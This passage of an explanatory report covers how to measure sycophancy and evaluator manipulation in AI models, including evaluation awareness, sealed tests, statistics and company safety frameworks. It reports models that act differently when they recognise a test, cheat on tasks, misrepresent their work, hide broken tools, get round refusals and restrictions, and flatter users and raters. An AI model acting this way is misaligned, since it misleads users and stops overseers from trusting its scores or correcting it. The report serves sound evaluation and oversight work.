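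Giving every candidate the same prompts reduces the error, because an unusually easy set then helps them all. Some error remains, because a model's answers to the same prompt also vary by chance.

### Leaked questions and recognised tests

Test questions can enter the training data unintentionally, because developers collect text from the web, where researchers publish their tests. For example, the Reddit posts that Cheng and colleagues used to measure social sycophancy are public, so a model may have been trained on the forum's verdicts. It could then repeat the verdicts against those posters while still flattering users who describe new quarrels.

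A model may recognise a test it has never seen if the user in it seems unusual, like the inventor of the colour "Blellow" in Keough's audit. OpenAI uses the term "metagaming" for reasoning about how the model will be graded, rewarded or monitored, and says that test results affected by it can be treated like results on leaked questions. Metagaming is broader than evaluation awareness, because a model may think about its grade without distinguishing a test from training. In OpenAI's research, one model referred to both "the evaluation" and "the training environment".

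Metagaming can make a score too high or too low, because a model may be more careful when it expects a grader or more careless when it thinks nothing real is at stake. In July 2026, OpenAI found slightly more metagaming in GPT-5.6 Sol than in GPT-5.5. It was especially common in honesty tests that set the model impossible coding tasks, and very rare when the model answered resampled conversations.

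In September, OpenAI reported large improvements in honesty for GPT-6 Astra. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol had misrepresented its coding work more than four times as often as Astra, and was more than ten times as likely to leave out that its search tool was broken. But in simulations of coding work inside OpenAI, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol.

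To test whether this explained Astra's better behaviour in the simulations, OpenAI excluded every task on which either model had shown such awareness. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, compared with 53% fewer on all tasks. This is good evidence that the awareness Astra expressed did not cause the improvement. It doesn't rule out unexpressed awareness, which is a concern because OpenAI also found that Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did. The result also may not extend to flattery, since the simulations covered coding.

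Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, was more cautious. It found awareness in 41.1% of Astra's samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. Apollo said the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, partly because of this awareness and partly because it had only three days to test.

Similarly, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but mentioned that it was being tested significantly more often than earlier models did. Anthropic said this awareness had only modestly affected the model's behaviour so far.

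Anthropic examined Claude Mythos 5.2's internal activity and found awareness of being tested that was connected to a concrete choice in 43% of audit conversations. The figures for Claude Opus 5.5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 were 36%, 35% and 32%. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic says little about how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or by how much. The objection is fair, because readers can't adjust a sycophancy score without that information.

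Researchers can estimate the effect by running the same test with and without telling the model that it is a test. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, did this with a task designed to tempt models into cheating. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs normally and in 7% when the prompt said that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. Peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers only one task. But if Fable 5.2 behaves similarly when it recognises a test without being told, its scores on obvious tests will be much too favourable.

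Sometimes a developer decides that a test is no longer worth reporting. In October 2025, Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of extreme scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5, according to a passage quoted by Willison (2025). The model had often said that it was being tested, so Anthropic did not trust its behaviour to be representative.

### When a better score means a better model

Training against a measure can also correct the behaviour. This seems to have happened with GPT-5, which became less sycophantic with real users as well as in OpenAI's offline test. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues and by Rentschler and Roberts, quality rose for some time before it fell. A developer that stops early enough keeps the improvement, but needs a separate measure to know when.

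Tests that played no part in training provide better evidence of a real improvement. After it had finished training Astra, OpenAI wrote two tests of whether models respect restrictions. In the first, a second model has just refused to let the tested model take an action. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round the refusal in 5% of runs and Astra in none. In the second, the tested model meets a warning or an access restriction. In 64% of runs, Sol looked for another way to do what the warning or restriction was meant to prevent, compared with 19% for Astra. Astra can't have memorised these tests, though OpenAI cautions that finding no failures on one test does not show that the model will respect every restriction.

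To make the same kind of comparison for sycophancy, developers need a sealed test (prompts that nobody uses for training or for choosing between candidates), new kinds of prompt, and a sample of live conversations. Suppose a previous release was sycophantic 12% of the time on all of these, and four candidate successors all score 3% on the test used in training.

| | Test used in training | Sealed test, same kinds of prompt | New kinds of prompt | Live use |
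|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous release | 12% | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| Successor A | 3% | 4% | 5% | 4% |
| Successor B | 3% | 11% | 12% | 12% |
| Successor C | 3% | 4% | 11% | 9% |
| Successor D | 3% | 4% | 4% | 11% |

Successor A has improved almost everywhere, so the training worked. B has probably memorised the test questions. C has learned to handle the kinds of prompt in the test, such as requests to judge a poem, but still flatters people who ask about their business plans. D does well on every test but badly with real users, perhaps because it recognises tests or because real conversations are longer and more personal. To investigate, the developer could tell D that some of the test prompts are a test, as peralice did, and have it answer resampled conversations.

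In real results, the four measures wouldn't all show the same rate, because live users don't send the same mix of prompts as a test. Developers should therefore compare how far each measure fell from the previous release.

### The cost of keeping a test sealed

A sealed test contains examples of behaviour that the developer wants to correct but can't train on. How much this limits training depends on what the developer holds back. By the rule Aouad and colleagues found, randomly setting aside 10% of 300,000 comparisons would reduce the achievable improvement by less than 1%. Holding back verified answers also does little harm if a few are enough for training, as they were for Rentschler and Roberts. A developer with 1,000 verified answers might train on 100 and keep 900 for measuring false approvals.

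Holding back a whole kind of behaviour from training carries more risk for users. If the developer never trains on flattery about business plans, it can use that subject to check whether the model has become more honest in general. But if it hasn't, the model will keep flattering users who have bad business plans. For everyday flattery, a reasonable compromise is to keep each subject out of training for one or two releases, then train on it and hold back another. For serious harms such as validating delusions, developers should train on every example they have and pay for new test prompts.

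The people who provide the approval measure should also be separate from those whose ratings train the model. If the same labellers do both jobs, the model may learn what they tend to miss, and their verdicts will then make it look better than it is.

A sealed test also loses some of its value when the developer acts on the result. Suppose a model must score below 5% before release, its true rate is 6%, and the standard error is again one percentage point. The model has a 16% chance of passing by luck. If the developer responds to each failure by submitting another version that is no better, up to five versions in total, the chance that one passes is 58%. The developer should retest any passing version on new prompts, which would catch about five in six of the lucky ones. It should also publish the number of versions it tried.

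## Telling a real rise from noise

Even a sealed test that nobody has trained against gives a slightly different score each time, because it samples only some of the possible conversations and a model's answers vary by chance. A developer comparing two releases can therefore report a rise that did not happen (a false alarm) or fail to detect a real one (a missed rise).

A false alarm causes some delay and a second test, which will usually reveal the mistake. After a missed rise, nobody has a reason to look again, so the release reaches users, and their ratings help to train its successor. Frequent false alarms do harm too, because people start to ignore them, but a missed rise is usually worse. Yet statisticians conventionally accept a 20% chance of missing an effect and only a 5% chance of a false alarm.

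### How many conversations a comparison needs

With those settings, the number of conversations to test from each release is:

conversations per release = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the old and new rates, and 7.85 comes from the two error rates. Detecting a rise in sycophancy from 5% to 6% takes about 8,150 independent conversations per release. With 1,000, the test would detect the rise about one time in six. A larger rise, from 5% to 10%, takes only about 430.

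A developer who is more worried about missed rises can use a looser test and repeat it only when it flags a release. At the 5% level, half the false alarms are apparent falls, so 2.5% of unchanged releases look worse. At the 20% level, 10% of them look worse, but the test catches 94% of real rises to 6% with the same 8,150 conversations. If a flagged release must also fail a second test of the same size on fresh conversations, false alarms drop to 1% and the developer still catches 88% of those rises. Both figures are better than those of the single strict test.

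### Twenty indicators at once

A developer who tracks many indicators will get false alarms even with a strict test. If 20 independent indicators are each tested at the 5% level and nothing has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm, up or down, is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% significance level by 20 and test each indicator at 0.25%. But detecting a rise from 5% to 6% would then take about 15,500 conversations per release. Holm's method is slightly less strict, because it relaxes the threshold after each indicator that meets it. The Benjamini-Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged indicators. It suits a first screening better, since a retest can remove the few false alarms.

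These corrections work only if they cover every comparison the developer made. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, applies them to all pairs of models, including those a user might prefer not to report. Keough used the Benjamini-Hochberg method on the eight main tests in the Gemini audit, and the main findings remained statistically significant.

### Repeated prompts and imperfect graders

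The figure of 8,150 assumes independent conversations, but testers often reuse prompts or ask several questions about one text. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that the standard error for one reading test tripled after accounting for questions that shared a passage. A test would then need nine times as many questions for the same precision.

The loss from repetition can be estimated with a design effect, the factor by which it inflates the required sample:

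design effect = 1 + (answers per prompt − 1) × correlation between answers to the same prompt

Keough had about 25 answers per prompt and a correlation of 0.171, which gives a design effect of about 5. With that much repetition within each release, a developer who compared only the overall averages would need about 42,000 answers per release instead of 8,150. Collecting more answers to the same prompts soon stops helping. In one of Miller's examples, a second answer to each question cuts the variance by a third, but no number of extra answers can cut it by more than two-thirds.

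However, if both releases answer the same prompts and their results have a correlation of 0.5, a prompt-by-prompt comparison needs only about 4,100 prompts.

Mistakes by the grader model also blur the difference between releases. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, set out the relationship, which for sycophancy becomes:

observed rate = true rate × share of sycophantic answers caught + (1 − true rate) × share of other answers wrongly flagged

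A grader that catches 80% of sycophantic answers and wrongly flags 5% of the others would flag 8.75% of answers when the true rate is 5%, and 9.5% when it is 6%. The one-point rise therefore appears as only 0.75 points, and detecting it now takes about 23,000 conversations per release.

Developers can reverse the formula to recover the true rate, but they first need people to label enough answers to measure the grader's mistakes. Keough's grader missed three of the nine answers that human raters considered sycophantic. With only nine cases, the share it catches could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 93%. In one example from Lee and colleagues, 200 human-labelled answers narrow the estimated rate to a range about 10 points wide, which is still too wide to detect a one-point change.

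A bigger sample does not help if the grader's error rates differ between the two releases. If the grader above wrongly flagged 6% of the new release's harmless answers instead of 5%, the observed rate would rise by 0.95 points with no change in sycophancy, which is more than a real one-point rise would produce.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that a grader model can rank two models in the wrong order. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the grader scored it 12.7 points lower, with a margin of error that excluded zero. A correction that assumed the grader made the same mistakes with both models widened the false gap to 33 points. Correcting each model's score with human labels for its own answers put Gemma ahead, but exaggerated its lead. Developers should therefore check the grader against human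 labels separately for each release.

### Three alarm rules on one series

A developer with a series of releases also needs a rule for when to act. The table shows three rules applied to an invented series, with about 2,000 independent conversations per release and a standard error of roughly half a percentage point. The fixed limit triggers an alarm when the rate exceeds 8%. The jump rule triggers one when the rate rises by at least two percentage points from the last release.

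The third rule is a cumulative-sum chart, which adds up small deviations from a baseline:

new sum = old sum + (rate − baseline) − allowance, or zero if the result is negative

The allowance keeps small random deviations from building up. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, recommends setting it to half the shift the chart is meant to catch, so a chart designed to catch a one-point rise has an allowance of 0.5. The baseline here is 5%, and the alarm sounds when the sum exceeds 2.

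| Release | Sycophancy rate | Change from last release | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | – | 0 |
| 2 | 5.3% | +0.3 | 0 |
| 3 | 5.9% | +0.6 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 6.4% | +0.5 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 6.9% | +0.5 | 2.7 (alarm) |
| 6 | 7.3% | +0.4 | 4.5 (alarm) |
| 7 | 7.6% | +0.3 | 6.6 (alarm) |
| 8 | 10.1% (alarm) | +2.5 (alarm) | 11.2 (alarm) |

The cumulative sum detects the slow rise at release 5. The jump rule and the fixed limit don't trigger until the sudden rise at release 8, even though the rate is already up by half at release 7. The jump rule is best for moderate sudden rises. If the rate had gone straight from 5% to 7% and stayed there, the jump rule would have triggered at once, the cumulative sum one release later, and the fixed limit never.

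Hospitals face the same choice. *Comparison of control charts for monitoring clinical performance using binary data* (Neuburger, Walker and colleagues, 2017) found that cumulative-sum charts detected small increases faster, while a simpler chart with fixed control limits worked well for large ones. A developer can run the jump rule and the cumulative sum together, and keep a fixed limit for rates that are unacceptable whatever the trend.

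Raising the alarm limit reduces false alarms but delays the detection of real rises. Sibanda and Sibanda (2007), in *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring*, used a CUSUM chart to track newborn babies in poor condition at a hospital in Bristol. For first-time mothers, the usual rate was 0.60%. The chart would take an average of 710 births to detect a 50% rise in the odds, but would also give a false alarm about every 1,730 births. A higher limit would raise those averages to 1,300 and 4,420. They chose the lower limit because they considered missed problems worse than false alarms. The chart gave two alarms in 1,966 births during 2005, so at least one of them could easily have been false.

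A cumulative sum also depends heavily on its baseline. If release 1 had a true rate of 6% but scored 5% by chance, every unchanged successor would add about half a point to the sum, and the alarm would eventually sound even though the rate had not risen. The developer should measure the baseline release with many more conversations than the other releases.

None of these rules can establish a long-term trend from a handful of releases. If only chance separated three releases, their scores would still come out in rising order one time in six. With eight releases, the correlation between release number and score has to be at least 0.71 to be significant at the 5% level. Testing more conversations makes each score more precise, so a developer can be sure that release 8 is worse than release 1. But the developer can still have little basis for predicting release 9, because more conversations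 don't add releases to the trend.

### Reading indicators together

A rise in approval can be good or bad news, depending on what happened to verified quality, so combinations of indicators are more informative than single ones. Several indicators are also less likely to rise together by chance. If two independent indicators each have a 2.5% chance of a false rise, both will rise falsely in only about one in 1,600 comparisons.

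| Pattern | Likely meaning | Other explanation | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval up, verified quality up | The model has improved | Test questions leaked into training | Use new questions, and confirm that false approvals have not risen |
| Approval up, verified quality flat, false approvals up | Warning of evaluator manipulation | The remaining mistakes are on harder questions, or evaluators have become more lenient | Compare questions both releases got wrong, and have the same evaluators rejudge stored answers |
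| Persuasion up, nothing else changed | Greater capability, with no sign that it affects evaluators | The new topics or instructions suit the new model | Retest the old model alongside it, with several sets of instructions |
| Public sycophancy score down, sealed or live measures up | The public test is a spent indicator, which no longer tracks sycophancy | Users are raising more personal topics, or the tests use different graders | Have both releases answer the same recent conversations, and use one grader |
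| Instant ratings high, later ratings falling | A growing endorsement gap | Contented users ignored the follow-up survey, or people rate everything lower in hindsight | Follow up a random sample with a high response rate, and compare the fall with an earlier release's |

The second pattern calls for the fastest response because it shows evaluators accepting more wrong answers. A rise in persuasion alone is not a reason to delay a release.

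Finding no significant change in verified quality is not enough to call it flat. If approval rises by three points and verified quality by one, but the quality figure has a margin of error of four points, quality may have risen as much as approval. The developer needs a larger test before treating the gap as a warning.

Two indicators that share a grader model are not independent, since one change in how it marks answers can move both. The developer should decide which combinations to watch before seeing the results, because twenty indicators form 190 pairs and some will look alarming by chance. When a pattern does appear, the developer should first check the data for mistakes, as Sibanda and Sibanda advise for hospitals.

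### Averages that hide small groups

Like an average rating, an overall sycophancy rate can hide harm to a small group. Suppose 2% of users are easily swayed, as in one simulation by Williams and colleagues, and the rate of sycophantic replies to them rises from 10% to 40%. If the rate for everyone else falls from 5% to 4.4%, the overall rate stays at 5.1%.

Keough's audit contains a milder version of this. Without added instructions, the pass rate on prompts that demanded praise fell from 72% in Gemini 2.0 to 43% in Gemini 2.5. Across all three sets of instructions, the pass rate on prompts with false assumptions rose slightly, from 97.5% to 98.4%. A developer who looked only at prompts with false assumptions would have seen a small improvement.

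If the developer knows which group to watch, detecting a change from 10% to 40% takes only about 30 conversations with that group from each release, or a random sample of about 1,500. Checking 50 possible groups with a correction for multiple tests would take about 60 conversations from each group. Sibanda and Sibanda warn that splitting the data into more groups leaves fewer cases in each and produces more false signals. If the developer doesn't know which group is at risk, it can search for one in half of the conversations and test whether the result holds in the other half.

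Rare but severe cases also need their own count. If the share of answers with the worst possible score doubled from 0.1% to 0.2%, the mean on a five-point scale would rise by at most 0.004 points. Finding no severe cases in a sample of 3,000 conversations is weak reassurance, since that result is still compatible with a rate of 0.1%.

After a release, a cumulative-sum chart can track these cases conversation by conversation. In the hospital study, an event half as common took about twice as long, on average, to trigger an alarm. At the 0.076% rate of severe reality distortion potential that Sharma and colleagues found, the hospital's chart would therefore detect a 50% rise after about 5,600 conversations and give a false alarm about every 14,000. A company that labelled 100,000 conversations a day would get about seven false alarms daily, so it would need a much higher alarm threshold. It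 should also have people check the flagged conversations for grader errors, with users' permission where possible.

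## Thresholds in company frameworks and law

A statistical alarm does not oblige a developer to act, so several AI companies have published frameworks that set out which dangers they test for and how they will respond. Where these frameworks cover manipulation, they mostly treat it as something people might do with a model, such as running a propaganda campaign.

### Google DeepMind's manipulation level

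Google DeepMind's framework centers on critical capability levels, which are abilities that could lead to severe harm without safeguards. In September 2025, Flynn, King and Dragan announced a level for harmful manipulation in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (2025). Under the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), a model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and severe additional harm could reasonably follow. The company calls the level exploratory and gives no figure for what counts as a substantial change.

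An alert threshold sits slightly below each critical level and is meant to flag when the critical level might be reached before the next full assessment. In Google DeepMind's cybersecurity tests, Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges, which put it over the alert threshold. It completed none of 13 harder challenges that simulate whole attacks, so the company concluded that it was below the critical level, but kept its safeguards in place. For manipulation, the company says only that the model's results were not near the alert threshold. Without the threshold's value, outsiders can't tell how far below it the results were.

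Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, added "tracked" levels for harm that is significant but not severe. One covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and another covers models that might evade human oversight. The company did not add a tracked level for manipulation. It kept the wording of the critical level for manipulation and raised only the recommended security against theft or tampering with the model.

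Two smaller changes could make warnings less likely. Previously, a later version of a model needed a new assessment if it had meaningful new capabilities or performed materially better. Now it needs one only if the company also believes that the improvement could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. The new framework also allows the company to update an alert threshold after a model crosses it, provided the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level, whereas the old one suggested additional tests. The change log covers both changes only with a line about "more detail" on risk management.

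Moving a threshold makes trends harder to follow, even when the change is reasonable. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had triggered an alert for weapons of mass destruction. After Google DeepMind revised its framework in September 2025, Gemini 3 Pro did not trigger one, although it did better than Deep Think on some biology questions. The company kept its safeguards and says the revised framework reflects real-world harm more accurately. It could have made the comparison clearer by publishing both models' results under the old and new thresholds.

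*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of the research organisation GovAI, welcomes the tracked levels but criticises the lack of outside accountability. The framework does not specify who can block a release or when outside experts will be involved.

### What the manipulation level misses

Because the manipulation level concerns misuse, Google DeepMind judges whether a model has reached it mainly by efficacy, meaning how much the model changes people's beliefs and behaviour when someone instructs it to. This is why Gemini 3 Pro's more frequent manipulative cues did not bring it closer to the level. The company also gives more weight to harmful outcomes than to harm in the process itself, such as bypassing someone's reasoning.

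A model could therefore get its own raters to approve more wrong answers without approaching the alert threshold. Nobody would have told it to manipulate them, and a rater's mistake about a piece of code is unlikely to cause severe harm by itself.

The company might not run the manipulation test on a new version, because it decides whether a full assessment is needed by looking at factors such as the model's origin, size and scores on general benchmarks. An update like the one that made OpenAI's GPT-4o sycophantic could greatly change a model's manner while barely affecting any of these.

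The tracked level for evading oversight is more relevant, because the company may consider a model's tendencies as well as its capabilities. A model that deliberately deceived its graders could raise concern under this level, but one that had only picked up a habit of sounding confident probably would not.

### OpenAI's treatment of persuasion

In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the categories it tracks under its Preparedness Framework, its main policy on severe risks. It said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Marchetti reports in *OpenAI Publishes Frontier Governance Framework Aligning with California and EU AI Regulations* that critics complained the company dropped the category quietly.

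Manipulation reappeared in May 2026 in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the EU. OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The newer document divides cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control into three tiers of increasing danger but has no tiers for manipulation. OpenAI argues that monitoring models after release may address manipulation better than testing them beforehand.

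This argument is weak for evaluator manipulation, because misled evaluators have already helped to train and select a model by the time it is released. It works well for influence operations, where a single political post can look harmless and investigators may recognise a campaign only when they see many accounts working together.

OpenAI's tiers come closest to evaluator manipulation in the loss of control category. One example in the second tier is a model that can insert subtle flaws into software that "survive expert review". A high false approval rate among expert programmers would be relevant evidence. But the tier describes deliberate sabotage by a very capable model, so a gradual rise in ordinary mistakes that reviewers miss would not necessarily count.

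After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI committed to treating behaviour problems as a reason to block a launch. Sycophancy can therefore stop a release, but OpenAI has not published a score at which it would. The risk tiers it published a year later do not include sycophancy.

### Anthropic, Meta and xAI

Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models in high-stakes settings, and automated research. Harmful manipulation appears in a separate framework that Anthropic wrote to comply with the law. Anthropic did not list manipulation among the risks when it announced that framework in December 2025, but its July 2026 summary includes it. Anthropic also tests new models for sycophancy, but the Responsible Scaling Policy has no threshold for it.

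METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 12 developers with published policies, including Meta and xAI. Meta's framework of February 2025 covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, but not manipulation. xAI's framework of August 2025 set a numerical limit on a related behaviour, dishonesty. A model could be released only if it was dishonest less than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. That limit is too loose to give an early warning, since a model that lied in 49% of cases would pass. MASK also doesn't measure whether anyone believes the lies.

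Neither Google DeepMind's framework nor OpenAI's tiers set a sycophancy rate or an approval gap that would block a release. This vagueness is common. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored every company below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, partly because companies define many thresholds with words such as "severe" without explaining how to measure them.

### The EU's code of practice

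The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must assess the risk of harmful manipulation, along with the risks of cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. The definition of harmful manipulation covers persuasion, deception and personalised targeting aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions.

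The code requires signatories to test their models with up-to-date methods, define measurable risk tiers, and justify their decision to release a model. The tests can cover a model's capabilities, its propensities and its effects on people. The code does not prescribe a persuasion test or a maximum score, so companies choose their own.

A company could probably satisfy the code with a study of political persuasion, without checking whether its raters were approving more wrong answers. Staff who decide on a release might count as high-stakes decision-makers, but a labeller comparing two poems would not. The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for these models since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the legal news site Mondaq. The threat of fines gives companies a reason to take their own tiers seriously, but it doesn't extend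 those tiers to evaluator manipulation.

### Would an outside review notice a worsening trend?

Anthropic publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and submits it to outside review. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) rated the risk of misaligned models contributing to a catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026, Anthropic's rating was "low". The process can therefore register an increase in risk, but the verbal ratings don't show how large the increase was.

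In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's reviewers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that "low" was the best guess for the risk. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions.

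METR had much more access to private data for a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but disagreed with Anthropic about a threshold, thinking it plausible that the company's models had already crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research. Outside reviewers can evidently challenge a company's reading of its own thresholds if they see enough of the evidence.

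These reviews would probably still miss a gradual increase in evaluator manipulation. The ratings concern catastrophic harm, so the false approval rate could rise from 20% to 30% without changing them. A rating that depends on limited capabilities also does little to track what models do unprompted.

Evaluator manipulation could even make the reports too favourable. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases part of its case against hidden misalignment on the company's alignment tests and includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, according to its contents list. If Claude tended to approve whatever Anthropic had written, its review would be little evidence that the assessment was sound. Anthropic could check this by adding deliberate errors to copies of the assessment and counting how many Claude caught.

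### Fixed limits and graded responses

The main argument for a fixed limit is that the developer chooses it before knowing the result. A company that announces in March that it will not release a model with a sycophancy rate above 8% will find it awkward to accept 9% in June, even if the product is finished and a competitor is about to launch. An auditor can also check whether the company kept to the limit. OpenAI had no such limit in April 2025, when it had to weigh its testers' vague unease against users' clear preference for the new model.

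The case against fixed limits is that nobody knows what rate of sycophancy or false approval leads to serious harm. Anthropic (2026) revised its policy after more than two years in which it struggled to determine when models had crossed its thresholds. A published limit also gives developers a reason to train on the test or choose a lenient grader.

A fixed limit can also block the better model. If the false approval rate rose from 40% to 50% but the new model made far fewer mistakes, evaluators could approve fewer wrong answers in total, yet a 45% limit would block the release. The rise deserves an explanation, but it alone doesn't justify keeping the older model.

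Graded responses handle this better because the developer can act on weak evidence without cancelling a release. The table uses invented figures to show how this might work if evaluators approved 20% of a reference release's wrong answers.

| Result for the new release | Response |
|---|---|
| 24% in one test | Re-measure with new questions, and have the same evaluators rejudge the reference release's answers |
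| 24% again | Investigate which subjects and kinds of answer account for the rise |
| The investigation traces the rise to a reward used in training | Change the training signal, for example by giving less weight to ratings of answers that nobody has checked, and retrain |
| Still 24% after retraining, or a confirmed result above 30% | Delay the release |

If the investigation found that the remaining mistakes were on harder questions, the release could go ahead. The developer should still publish the result so that outsiders can see whether the same explanation recurs.

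A graded system lets a company under commercial pressure keep investigating and never reach the last step. To prevent this, the company should commit in advance to the result that triggers each step, a deadline for the investigation, and a person outside the product team who can delay the release. It may revise the numbers as the science improves, but only before it sees a new model's results, and it should publish the reference release's scores under both the old and new rules.

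Delaying a release often does fairly little harm, because users can keep using the current model. The delay does more harm if the new model fixes a serious fault, in which case the developer could release it to a small group while retraining it. For severe harms such as validating delusions, a fixed limit is still useful alongside the graded steps, since a developer shouldn't need to understand the cause of a sharp rise before holding back the model.
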